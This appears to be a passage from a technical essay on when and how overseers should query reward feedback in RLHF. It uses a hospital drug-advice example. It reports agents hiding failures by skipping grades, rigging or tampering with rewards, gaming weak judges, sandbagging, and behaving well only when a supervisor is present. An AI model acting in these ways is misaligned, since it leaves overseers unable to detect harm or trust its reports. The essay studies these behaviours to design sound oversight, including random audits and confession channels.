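This is βd log k more than a single round gives. Going from one round to four adds as much as going from four to 16. The prediction assumes that distances add up across rounds and that α and β stay the same, so each new reward model must be as good as the single one would have been. If a fixed number of comparisons is split among the rounds, each model may be worse, especially if a round has fewer than the roughly 2,000 comparisons their reward models needed and does not reuse earlier labels.

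*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested the approach over four rounds. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled preferences on the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. The policy had 410 million parameters and the main reward models had 70 million. After one round, the true reward collapsed to below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but after four rounds it stayed positive even at high divergences. The gap between predicted and true reward shrank from round to round, though improvements levelled off after three rounds and some over-optimisation remained.

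The fourth round could draw on four times as many labels as the first, so part of the improvement might come from the larger number. Training on all the labels together worked best, but reward models trained on only the latest 1,000 instructions also clearly outperformed the first-round model, which had learned from the same number. This is good evidence that labels on the changed policy's answers help for reasons beyond their number. Wolf and colleagues did not compare the four rounds with a single round that collected the same total number of labels on the original policy's answers.

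The new labels also have to arrive before the policy is badly over-optimised. The most reliable method restarted the policy from its original version in every round and trained it against the new reward model. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy instead, it over-optimised again in the second round and did not recover, and its average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. By then its answers had become less varied, so training had a narrower range of answers to learn from. An overseer who does not restart the policy therefore has more reason to query before problems appear.

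When labels are collected more often, the labeled answers are closer to those the current policy would give. Asghari and colleagues describe three options for a 9-billion-parameter language model. The offline version collects every label on the original policy's answers. The periodic version collects 25,600 labels at a time, then retrains the reward model and the policy from their starting points. The online version updates both after every 64 labels. They note that periodic collection improves on offline collection, and that shorter periods improve it further, but each retraining adds computation. The online version avoids this added computation by updating the existing models instead of retraining them.

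Asghari and colleagues' full online method needed fewer than 20,000 simulated labels to match offline training with 200,000. Timing alone may not explain this tenfold reduction, because the method also uses the reward model's uncertainty to choose which answers to compare. A steady supply of new labels is also not enough if the policy update is unstable. Earlier online methods often improved for a while and then collapsed, even though they kept receiving new labels. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number to every reinforcement signal.

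According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developers of commercial systems rarely run RLHF just once, and they keep updating the preference data and reward models. Learned rewards also need updating outside language models. *Actively Learning Costly Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* replaces computationally demanding chemistry and engineering simulations with a neural network, and uses active learning to update it as the situations and rewards the agent meets change during training.

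Some recent methods update the reward model without new human labels. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the reward model access to the policy's internal activations and updates it at every training step on pairs of the policy's latest answers. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) also uses self-supervision to improve the reward model on groups of current answers. Such updates may keep the scores more consistent as the policy changes. But if the reward model rates a dangerous dose highly because it never learned that the dose is dangerous, more ungraded answers cannot supply that information.

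### Constant, declining and rising schedules

If queries continue throughout training, exactly how they are spread over time may matter little. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) compared three schedules with the same total number of queries on simulated walking and robotic manipulation tasks. The constant schedule asked for the same number of comparisons in every session. The declining schedule began with twice that number, and the rising one with half. In ten runs per task with a simulated teacher that never made mistakes, neither alternative did much better than the constant schedule in most environments.

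All three schedules kept sending queries, so the result doesn't contradict the failure in Pong. The training method, *PEBBLE* (2021), may also have made the timing of queries less important. Before the first query, the agent practises varied behaviour, so the early labels cover more than the movements of an untrained robot. PEBBLE recalculates the rewards for all the agent's past experience whenever the reward model changes. In tests with 1,400 queries on a four-legged robot, this recalculation significantly improved performance, and the varied practice improved it further.

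A constant schedule can still favour old behaviour if the program draws its queries from everything the agent has ever done. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) calculates the size of this bias. Suppose the agent produces N recorded runs, one at a time, and after each one the program labels the same number of pairs, chosen at random from all the runs so far. If the later run in a pair is number j, the expected number of labels for that pair is proportional to

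N/(j − 1) − 1

With 100 runs, a pair whose later run is the 11th gets nine times as many labels as a pair whose later run is the 51st, because it has been available for longer. The hospital would have the same bias if it sent the pharmacist a fixed number of answers each week, picked from the whole archive. To check the current model, it should pick them from that week's answers.

### When labels gathered once did no harm

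Early labels remain useful if they already cover the kinds of answer the policy will learn to give. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) compared labels on a model's own current answers with labels on answers from a fixed public dataset. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The same automatic judge labelled both sets of answers. The table gives each model's length-adjusted win rate against reference answers in a standard test.

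| Training data | Llama-3 (8B) | Zephyr (7B) | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| One round, fixed answers | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| One round, own answers | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Two rounds, both with fixed answers | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Two rounds, fixed then own answers | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |

For Llama-3, a second round of training with the fixed answers added almost nothing, while labels on its own answers added nearly 13 percentage points. Zephyr gained more from the fixed answers at first and more from its own answers afterwards. Phi-2 got slightly worse when trained on its own answers in either position shown.

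Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing training into two stages. A model that has not yet learned the preferences needs varied examples, which its own answers may not provide. Once it has roughly learned them, it benefits more from high-quality answers close to what it already writes. An overseer could begin by labelling existing answers and move to the model's own as it improves. But the results for Zephyr and Phi-2 do not justify front-loading labels on the early clips in Christiano and colleagues' failed variant. Those clips showed only what an untrained agent did, while the fixed dataset contained answers from outside the model, including kinds it could not yet write.

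Which labels help most also depends on the task. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) found that labels on the model's own answers helped most in mathematics and coding, where answers are right or wrong. Labels on answers the model didn't write helped more with creative writing and personal recommendations, and a mixture did better than either kind alone. Questions about drug interactions mostly have right and wrong answers, so the hospital would probably gain more from grading the model's current answers.

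Early labels are also less risky when the learner works from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, since a better policy adds no new cases. *Which Rewards Matter?* found that using more of the label budget on random labels at the start could help when rewards were rare, because the labels were more likely to include the situations where an episode ends. But when most steps had a reward, it could hurt by using up labels that would have been more informative elsewhere.

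## When the agent gains by not asking

The agents described so far skip a query because they undervalue the information or believe they already have it. Expecting a low grade can also give an agent a reason to skip a query, depending on what the training program records for ungraded answers and what the overseer does after a low grade.

### When unseen rewards count in full

Suppose a correct answer now has a reward of 1, a harmful one has a reward of −1, and the query cost is 0.2. Schulze and Evans stress that an action's reward counts towards the return even if the agent does not query it. A harmful answer therefore contributes −1.2 if the model asks for a grade and −1 if it does not. Not asking saves 0.2, the same as after a correct answer, so the model gains nothing extra by hiding the harm.

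Bad results are often the most useful for the agent to see. Suppose the same question will come up 50 more times, and a grade has a 30% chance of moving the agent from a harmful answer to a correct one, which raises the reward by 2 each time. The query then adds 0.3 × 50 × 2 = 30 to the expected return and subtracts 0.2. This agent skips a query only if the grade would improve the expected return from its later answers by less than the 0.2 subtracted.

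The overseer may still want more grades than the agent requests. If the model correctly predicts that its answer will get a low grade and has no better one, the grade won't change what it does. The hospital could use that grade to send such questions to the pharmacist, but the model's return does not include that benefit.

No training program can calculate this return, because it would need the rewards that nobody observed. It must substitute something for them, and the substitute can give the agent a reason not to ask.

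### When training counts only observed rewards

The simplest substitute for a reward the agent doesn't ask about is zero. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are correct and earn 1, the other 200 are harmful and earn −1, and the model can predict which are harmful. The true average is 0.6. Each query subtracts 0.2, so asking about a correct answer scores 0.8 and asking about a harmful one scores −1.2, while not asking scores 0. The model gets its highest total, 640, by asking about only the correct answers, compared with 400 if it asked about all of them. The pharmacist's grades then average 1.0 because she never sees the 200 harmful answers.

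Training does not correct those answers either, because a harmful answer that nobody grades scores 0. Advising the ward to phone the pharmacist would have a true reward of 0, which is 1 better than the harmful answer, but it would also score 0. Training favours a replacement only if it would earn more than 0.2, because only then does the agent gain by asking about it.

When the model is unsure, it asks only if the expected reward is greater than c. An answer that is correct with probability p has an expected reward of 2p − 1, so the model asks only if p is above 0.6. It never asks about an answer that is equally likely to be right or wrong, although the overseer would learn the most from grading such an answer.

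The better the model predicts its own failures, the more misleading the grades become. A model that cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones expects 0.6 from each, so it asks about all of them and the pharmacist sees all 200 failures. Now suppose a warning sign, such as an unfamiliar drug name, accompanies 90% of the harmful answers and 10% of the correct ones. The 260 answers with the sign average −0.38 and the other 740 average 0.95, so the model asks only about the 740, and the pharmacist sees only 20 of the 200 failures.

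This behaviour appeared in a small experiment, the first grid tests of monitored tasks, where the learner that counted unseen rewards as 0 learned to cross penalty squares without asking. Mohammedalamen and Bowling's plant-watering robot also counted unseen rewards as 0, but it asked all the time. The arithmetic shows which behaviour scores best, but a particular learner may not find it.

Leaving ungraded answers out of the average has a similar effect. If the overseer judges the model by its average grade, the model does best not to request grades for answers likely to lower that average. This can leave more answers ungraded than counting ungraded answers as zeros does. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, an answer with an expected grade of 0.7 would lower an average of 0.9, so the model wouldn't request a grade for it even if queries were free. Dropping ungraded answers from the training updates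 can also teach the model to give bad answers without requesting grades. After a bad grade, the update makes the model less likely to give that answer and request a grade, but it can make the model more likely to give the same answer without a request.

A reward model can make matters worse if it learns only from grades the agent asked for. In the example, it was trained on 800 rewards of 1 and none of −1, so it may predict about 1 for the harmful answers too. If so, every answer scores 1 without a query, while even a correct answer scores only 0.8 with one. The agent stops asking, and the average score is 1.0 while the true average is still 0.6. Luo and colleagues' reward model did not have this problem because they chose the ungraded questions at random.

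Seeing many other rewards may not correct the agent's optimism. Parisi and colleagues describe a version of their corridor with two coins, where every empty cell gives a visible penalty that grows with its distance from the large coin. An optimistic agent still takes the small coin, because both coins look equally valuable to it and the small one is nearer, so taking it ends the penalties sooner.

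### When the answer changes what comes next

A grade can also affect what the agent is allowed to do later. Suppose the model averages 0.5 on questions about children, on the usual scale, and the pharmacist would average 0.9. If the model gets a poor grade, the hospital will give her all such questions. With 100 of them left and a 30% chance that a query leads to a poor grade, asking reduces the model's expected return by 0.3 × 100 × 0.5 = 15, plus the query cost. The hospital's expected gain would be 0.3 × 100 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 12, before paying for her time.

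Counting unseen rewards in full does not remove this incentive to avoid querying, because the return includes only rewards for answers the model gives. But the incentive exists only if training credits a query with what happens on later questions. If training scores each answer separately, losing future questions does not make the model less likely to query.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies a stronger form of the problem, in which the answer decides which reward the agent will pursue. Its example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. In a small grid, money is worth 10 under the banker's reward, a stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor's, and each step subtracts 0.1. Until the agent asks a parent, the learning process gives each reward function a probability of one half.

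In one test, both parents would say "doctor", and the agent's beliefs already reflect this. If the agent asks the nearer parent and then fetches the stethoscope, it earns 0.7. If it goes straight to the money without asking, it is credited under the learning process with half of 10, less 0.1 for the step, or 4.9. The agent learned not to ask and earned a true reward of −0.1, while a corrected agent went directly to the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

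The same process can also produce pointless questions. When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent walked to the mother for an answer it could already predict. It earned 9.5, although it could have earned 9.9 by going straight to the money. Asking many questions therefore doesn't prove that an agent is open to correction, since an agent that can choose its grader may ask the more lenient one.

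Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's policy can change the reward function it will learn on average. They want a stronger property than the absence of rigging, which they call uninfluenceability. In an uninfluenceable process, facts about the environment determine the reward function, and the agent can only discover those facts. If R is a reward function, h the history of actions and observations, and μ a possible environment, then

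P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

The agent's actions may help it work out which environment it is in, but they do not change P(R | μ), the link between the environment and the right reward.

A third test shows why the stronger property matters. Each parent was equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other, so the choice of parent didn't favour either career on average. The designers had defined the mother's answer as correct, but the agent asked the father because he was closer. Its true average reward was 2.45 instead of the 5.2 it expected. A corrected agent asked the mother and earned 5.0.

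The correction uses the answer the agent would have received under a fixed default policy, here walking to the mother. Armstrong and colleagues compare it to telling an agent to maximise the reward that somebody would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent could write its own message, but it would learn nothing about the original one by doing so. In the hospital example, the target could be the grade the pharmacist would give under a marking guide that the model cannot affect, whether or not it asks.

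Preventing rigging makes the learning process less flexible. Armstrong and colleagues write that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers must settle a great deal in advance, which is difficult when drug guidance changes. In the experiments, simple learners did avoid questions when the rules rewarded it, but the researchers used tiny grids they had built to show the problem.

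### When the agent can affect the feedback itself

An agent may also be able to alter a grade, which makes asking for it useless. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that in ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a situation's reward only while it is in that situation. If something there makes the observed reward much too high, no other observation contradicts it.

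Their remedy is to let the agent learn about a situation's reward from other situations. If the agent receives false reports in at most q situations, it can learn the true reward of any situation that it can observe from one known to be safe, or from more than 2q situations, since a majority of those reports must be right. For example, there might be two situations, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and false reports in at most one of them. If the agent learns only each situation's own reward there, and the reports are 0 and 1, the true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. If it instead receives a report of both rewards in each situation, and the two reports agree, they must be correct. Everitt and colleagues argue that careful human evaluation can meet the condition for learning true rewards, because it can take place back in the laboratory.

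That proof assumes the agent draws the right conclusion from the extra reports. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) tested whether language models could use a verified record to judge if a reward reporter was honest. Three large models reliably caught a lying reporter but did not reliably clear an honest one. Their verdicts on honest reporters depended on irrelevant details, such as which letter stood for "honest". An agent acting on such verdicts would sometimes reverse correct rewards. The test required a one-token answer, so a model that could reason first might do better.

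*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) changes the training method instead. A supervisor gives each action an approval score that already accounts for its later effects, so the agent doesn't need to add up future scores. In every situation, the policy draws two actions independently. The agent carries out one, and the supervisor scores the other. Training adjusts the policy using only the scored action.

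Suppose an honest action deserves a score of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score the supervisor returns. If the supervisor scores the action the agent takes, honesty gets 1 and tampering gets 10. Now suppose the policy picks each action half the time, and separately draws one action to carry out and one for the supervisor to score. The action carried out adds 5 on average, whichever action the supervisor scores. Honesty then averages 6 and tampering 5, so training favours honesty by the correct margin of 1.

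Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples and could move the blocks that its feedback passed through. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent saw ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. The table gives results for ordinary reinforcement learning and for policy-gradient methods trained on approval.

| Training signal | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
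|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from using approval, which removes the incentive to set up later opportunities for tampering. Drawing the scored action separately reduced tampering to the rate of an agent that could gain nothing from it. The penalty failed even though its detector had caught nearly all of an ordinary agent's tampering. After training against the detector, the agent tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. An overseer who penalises only the concealment they detect could fail in the same way.

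The proof assumes that tampering shifts every score in a given situation by the same amount, which Uesato and colleagues consider too strong an assumption for many real settings. The assumption fails, for example, if an action raises only its own score. The supervisor in the experiments was also a trained network with accurate knowledge of the task, whereas people may find it hard to judge actions nobody carried out. This is easier with a drug question, because the pharmacist can judge a second answer by reading it, even if the ward never receives it.

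The same design weakens the incentive to skip queries. Suppose the model's request comes with the answer the ward receives, but the pharmacist grades the separately drawn answer. The chance of a missing grade is then the same whether the second answer is good or bad, so missing grades slow training on that question without favouring bad answers. But if the model never asks about some type of question, it still learns nothing about that type from training, so someone else has to make sure those questions are graded.

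### When the agent can tell that nobody is checking

Taking the decision away from the agent may not be enough if the agent can see when a check will happen. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tests this with an environment called the absent supervisor. The agent can reach its goal by a short path across a forbidden square or a longer path around it. In half of the episodes, a supervisor is present and subtracts 30 from the agent's reward for stepping on the square. In the other half, there is no penalty, although the designer objects just as much. The agent can see, but not control, whether the supervisor is present.

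*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the test, lists the rewards for each path. The long path is worth 41. The short path has a true value of 17, but the agent sees 47 when the supervisor is absent. An agent that takes the long path only under supervision therefore sees an average reward of 44, but its true average is 29. If it always took the long path, both averages would be 41.

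Leike and colleagues trained two standard deep reinforcement learning agents, and both learned to take the short path when the supervisor was absent. This is direct evidence that training can make behaviour depend on supervision without any plan to deceive. The visible rewards favoured this behaviour, and Leike and colleagues expected it because neither algorithm could infer the hidden penalty. They suggest randomised inspections, a penalty on behaviour that varies with supervision, or a reward model that applies the supervisor's judgement when the supervisor is away. The reward model would need grades that represent unsupervised behaviour, which selective queries would not provide.

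### Whether language models report their own failures

A language model that admits a mistake gives the overseer a reason to check its answer, so tests of self-reporting are the closest evidence on how a model would choose when to have its reward checked. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a model to write a confession after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the model should have followed and states whether it followed them. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer.

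OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it did not confess is higher, because the total includes cases where the model complied.

In another experiment, OpenAI used a weak judge to grade both the model's answers and its confessions. The model had to write sentences of set lengths, and the judge was poor at counting words. As the model learned to exploit the judge, its answers became less accurate but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end they reported nearly every failure.

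*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the same weak judge could reward cheating on a task but honesty in the confession that follows. If a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing, but a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the judge, the trick earns more reward on average. In the confession, a denial might also fool the judge half the time. An honest admission earns more if the judge can verify it more than half the time, which is likely because the model can point to the trick. The argument is weaker for subtle mistakes, because if the model writes that nothing went wrong, the judge may have to check the whole answer to find out.

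Barak and colleagues also compared a newer model's confessions before and after training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely in most tests to admit that the misbehavior had caused it to fail an objective. Such admissions seemed to become rarer in a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Most of the apparent misses in that test turned out to be borderline cases, in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it did so to avoid a score that would stop its deployment.

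OpenAI also trained a comparison model without a confession channel. This can show the effect of rewarding disclosure, but not how quickly a model would stop disclosing if each admission reduced the reward for its answer. The prediction that it would stop is based mainly on the arithmetic above and the experiments with simpler agents.

In related work, *HACKTRACE* (2026) trained code-writing models with a penalty based on a self-report probe, which is a trained detector rather than a verbal confession. Late in training, the models cheated in 50.9% of cases with a weak penalty, and in 0.5% with a penalty ten times as strong and a probe fitted to more complete labels. With a different detector, the weak penalty reduced cheating to zero. The result depends on both the detector and the size of the penalty, so it does not show that penalising self-reports always fails.

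Many reports are missing for a simpler reason: the model has not noticed the failure, so better incentives cannot make it ask. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) gave models the output of failed tool calls, such as a browser timeout or a crashed test run, and found that their final replies often did not report the failure faithfully. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents report a failure honestly when the input states it, and that most made-up values appear when they have to infer it. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), software agents overlooked their error while reasoning in 76% of cases. OpenAI likewise found that almost all unconfessed violations involved genuine confusion.

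### What the remedies change

One remedy is for the training program to record a pessimistic reward of −1 for every answer the model doesn't ask about. The model in the 1,000-answer example still asks only about the 800 correct answers, but the 200 harmful ones now score −1, which is their true reward, so training discourages them. The drawback is that the pharmacist has to grade 800 answers, all of them correct. A model that was unsure would ask about any answer with more than a 10% chance of being correct. If she can't keep up, training also discourages good answers that nobody had time to grade. Kazemipour and colleagues' cautious agent did well in simulated grids, but it too could miss good options whose rewards it never saw.

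A milder version records the average true reward of the answers the model skips. Suppose rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the model knows each one. If it skips everything below x, the skipped answers average x/2. At the boundary, asking and not asking score the same:

x − c = x/2, so x = 2c

With c = 0.2, the model skips the worst 40% of answers, which all score 0.2, and asks about the rest, so the pharmacist still has to grade 600 of every 1,000 answers. The overseer also has to grade some of the skipped answers to find their average score, so this remedy depends on mandated queries.

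Refunding the query cost after a bad grade works best when unseen rewards count in full, because the model then no longer gains 0.2 by leaving a failure ungraded. When unseen rewards count as zero, the refund raises the score for asking about a harmful answer from −1.2 to −1, still below the 0 for not asking. The overseer would have to add 1.2 instead of 0.2 to make the model indifferent, and training would then no longer discourage the harm. If the overseer added 1.5, a harmful answer would score 0.3, more than the harmless advice to phone the pharmacist. A refund of 0.2 also does little when a bad grade would reduce the model's later rewards by 50, as it would if the pharmacist took over the 100 remaining questions about children.

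Rewarding disclosure separately avoids rewarding the failure itself, since the model can also earn the honesty reward after a good answer. But the hospital would want to grade the answers the model admits are wrong. If those grades are used in training, an admission lowers the answer's score from 0 to −1, so honesty again reduces the main reward. OpenAI keeps the two rewards separate, so confessions help find problems but don't correct the main answer. The hospital could use admissions to protect patients and choose the grades for training by a rule that doesn't depend on them.

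Letting the overseer choose which answers are graded removes the model's incentive to skip requests. If the overseer picks 200 of the 1,000 answers at random, the pharmacist will see about 40 failures, and her grades will average about 0.6. Training will still favour correct answers even if the program keeps recording 0 for the other 800. A harmful answer has a one-in-five chance of scoring −1, so it averages −0.2, while a correct one averages 0.2. This uses a quarter of the gradings that the model would have requested for itself. But if the model can tell which answers the pharmacist will read, it can still learn to behave well only on those.

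## Fixed, random and targeted queries: what each guarantees

A model can save its good behaviour for checked answers only if it can predict which answers will be checked. Paul Christiano's proposal of counterfactual oversight prevents this by having the overseer choose cases at random after the model has acted on them, then label them and continue training the model on them. Christiano argues in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* that if the learner cannot predict which cases will be chosen, there can be no noticeable difference between the cases it trains on and the rest. A learner that does well on the training cases must then also do well on the others.

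At the hospital, the model would answer every question, and a program would then draw a random number for each answer and send 2% of the answers to the pharmacist. The model could not observe anything that depends on that number while writing, so any kind of question it can recognise is as common, on average, among the checked answers as among the others. If the checked answers average 0.9, the unchecked ones do too, apart from sampling error.

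Developers more often label a set of examples, train on it and then release the system. The released system may meet cases unlike the examples, or rely on patterns that held only among them. Christiano thinks random labelling during use is more than most systems need, and would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographic random number generator for it. But he values random labelling because it requires fairly few resources and should still work for very powerful systems.

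A related post, Christiano's *Human in counterfactual loop*, applies the idea to a machine that trades assets or operates heavy equipment. Each time the machine needs human feedback, it has a 0.001% chance of consulting a person. Whether or not it does, it acts on its prediction of what the person would say if consulted. Because the feedback may arrive long afterwards, the person can spend hours on a decision the machine made in seconds. One person can also oversee thousands of machines.

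The draw has to stay hidden while the model can still act on the case. In a long conversation, a model might notice a delay after its first reply and infer that the pharmacist is reading it. Training also has to continue, because a model cannot learn from grades it never receives.

### What unpredictable checks leave open

Random checks can take a long time to correct a mistake. Christiano's *Handling adversarial errors* considers a learner that gets feedback on 1% of its decisions. For each mistake, the learner makes an average of 99 bad decisions before one that receives negative feedback, so ten mistakes lead to about 1,000 bad decisions. Slow grading adds to the harm. If the model answers 500 questions a day and training on each grade takes two days, another 1,000 answers go out after the pharmacist receives the first bad one.

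This is tolerable if no small number of decisions matters much, which Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* makes precise. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can change the expected outcome, k the number of decisions made before new data can change the model, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is for the total loss, compared with a well-behaved model, to be at most of order

ρk√T

With ρ = 1 and k = 100, and ignoring constants, a million decisions could lose 100,000 in total, or an average of 0.1 each. A hundred million decisions could lose 1,000,000 in total, or an average of 0.01 each. Researchers can prove such bounds for simple learning problems but not for neural networks, though Christiano expects something similar to hold. If one wrong dose can kill a patient, ρ is so large that the bound is too large to be reassuring. Even low-stakes decisions can add up to serious harm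 if each step is too small or obscure for people to understand.

The overseer may also judge wrongly. If the pharmacist overlooks an interaction, random selection gives the model a representative sample of her mistakes, which training teaches it to repeat. *Learning with catastrophes* warns that a powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look inoffensive to a human judge. It suggests that the judge be a team of people and AI systems more competent than the system in training.

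The model's answer might also influence its own grade. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, recommends keeping the answer in a protected system until someone has independently produced the correct one. The pharmacist would write down a dose after reading only the question, and a program would compare it with the model's. Dai at first thought this would rule out interference with the grading, but changed his mind in the comments on the post. Training might produce a model whose goal is to make the program report a small difference by any means, instead of one whose goal is to make the difference small. The two behave identically in every training episode without interference, so the grades from those episodes don't show which model training has produced.

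### What a fixed timetable offers instead

Under a fixed timetable, the pharmacist might grade every 20th answer. A model that can count its answers could learn to take care only with the ones she grades, much as the agents in the absent-supervisor test behaved well only under supervision. A model that sees each question separately cannot count, but the timetable may still match something it can see. If one ward sends its questions in batches of 20, always in the same order, the pharmacist will grade the same kind of question every time. Her grades are then weak evidence about the other 19, even if the model has no tendency to exploit the pattern.

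In return, the overseer gets a predictable workload and a limit on delay. Any 20 consecutive answers include a graded one, so an error that affects every answer reaches the pharmacist within 20 answers, and after 10.5 on average. If a program instead selects each answer with a 5% chance, the error reaches the pharmacist after 20 answers on average, with a 36% chance of going unchecked for 20 answers and a 0.6% chance of going unchecked for 100.

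The overseer can get most of both advantages by picking one answer at random from each batch of 20. The pharmacist still grades exactly 50 in every 1,000, and there are never more than 38 ungraded answers in a row. The overseer has to wait until the model finishes the batch before picking, because if a grade came back after the fifth answer, the model could infer that nobody would check the next 15.

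Economists have studied the same choice in tax and insurance audits. Mookherjee and Png (1989), in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, showed that when audits are costly, the best policy is to audit at random. Suppose a false claim gains the claimant 10 if nobody audits it and loses 90 if somebody does. Auditing each claim with a probability just above 10% makes honesty the better choice, and auditing every claim would cost almost ten times as much without deterring any more false claims. Auditing every tenth claim would cost about the same as random auditing, but claimants who knew the schedule would cheat on the other nine. The analogy with training is imperfect because a claimant can consider the penalty in advance, while a model may change its behaviour only after receiving low grades.

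### Why chosen labels give a biased picture

An overseer looking for failures has good reason to send the pharmacist the doubtful answers. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are routine and contain 45 errors, while the other 100 concern unusual drugs and contain 40 errors. The true failure rate is 8.5%. A program selects each unusual answer with probability 0.5 and each routine one with probability 0.05. On average, the pharmacist reads 95 answers and finds about 22 errors, a failure rate of 23%.

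The program can remove this bias with inverse-probability weighting, which divides each result by the probability of selecting it. A graded unusual answer then counts as two answers and a graded routine one as 20. On average, the pharmacist finds 20 unusual errors, which count as 40, and 2.25 routine ones, which count as 45. The total is 85 errors in 1,000, which is the correct figure.

If the program never selects routine answers, the unusual errors still count as 40 and the estimate is 4%, because weighting can't correct for errors the pharmacist had no chance of finding.

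When selection probabilities are small, the estimate is right on average, but any single estimate may be far off, because each wrong answer with selection probability p adds 1/p − 1 to the variance of the estimated number of errors. With the probabilities above, the standard deviation of the estimated failure rate is 3.0 percentage points. If the program lowers the routine probability to 0.01 and spends the saved gradings on unusual answers, the standard deviation rises to 6.7 points. The pharmacist then finds no routine errors 64% of the time, and each one she finds adds ten points to the estimate.

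Selecting every answer with the same 9.5% probability would give a standard deviation of 2.8 points for the same number of gradings, slightly lower than the original targeted rule's. But the pharmacist would find only about eight errors instead of 22. A rule that finds more errors to correct may therefore be no better at measuring how common they are.

### Learning from weighted labels

In *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008) use the same weights to train classifiers. For each new case, their algorithm calculates a probability p from the case and the earlier labels, requests the label with that probability, and weights any label it receives by 1/p. Some earlier active learning methods might never find the best classifier, even with unlimited labels. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that theirs finds it in the long run if p never falls below some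 fixed p_min above zero.

The proof's worst-case bound is 2/p_min² times as many labels as ordinary learning needs, or 200 times as many when p_min is 0.1. The algorithm did much better in experiments with p_min at 0.1, where it trained ten decision trees on the first tenth of the data and then requested labels more often where the trees disagreed. On five standard datasets, it requested between 40% and 82% of the labels, and its error rate ranged from 3.1 percentage points below to 0.8 above that of a learner that saw every label.

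Another version of the algorithm lets p fall to zero on some cases and still finds the best classifier. It sets p to the largest difference in loss between the classifiers still under consideration. p is therefore zero when they would all have the same loss on a case whatever its label, because the label then cannot help choose between them. But the proof assumes that cases and labels keep following the same distribution. An overseer who expects drug guidance to change, or who wants to know the overall failure rate, still needs p to be above zero for every case.

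### Combining predictions with chosen and random labels

A reward model's predictions can make the estimate more precise. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, start from the average prediction and use the labels to correct it:

estimate = (1/n) × Σᵢ [fᵢ + (ξᵢ/πᵢ)(Yᵢ − fᵢ)]

Here fᵢ is the predicted grade of answer i, Yᵢ is its true grade, πᵢ is its selection probability, and ξᵢ is 1 if the pharmacist grades it and 0 if not. For example, if the reward model predicts 0.9, the pharmacist gives 0.4 and the selection probability is 0.1, the correction is −0.5/0.1 = −5. The estimate is right on average no matter how poor the predictions are, as long as every πᵢ is above zero. It is most precise when πᵢ is proportional to the typical size of the prediction error on answers like i.

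The overseer has to guess those sizes, usually from the reward model's uncertainty. Suppose the predictions are typically off by 0.05 on 900 routine answers and by 0.5 on 100 unusual ones, and the pharmacist can grade about 100 answers. The table gives the standard deviation of the estimated average grade when the program uses the correct sizes, and when it uses 0.05 for 50 routine answers whose predictions are actually off by 0.8.

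| Selection rule | Error sizes known | 50 large errors unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Same probability for every answer | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| Proportional to expected error | 0.008 | 0.025 |
| Average of the two probabilities | 0.009 | 0.022 |

When the error sizes are accurate, 100 chosen gradings are as informative as about 300 random ones, but with the hidden errors they are less informative than 100 random ones. The averaged rule does well in both cases because it gives every answer at least half its uniform probability. Even very misleading uncertainty scores can therefore only roughly double the sampling variance.

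Zrnic and Candès mix in uniform sampling for this reason. When labels arrive one at a time and the predictor keeps learning, they weight the two rules equally by default. They also occasionally ignore the uncertainty scores and use up whatever remains of the label budget so far, because a predictor that is always confident would otherwise leave labels unused.

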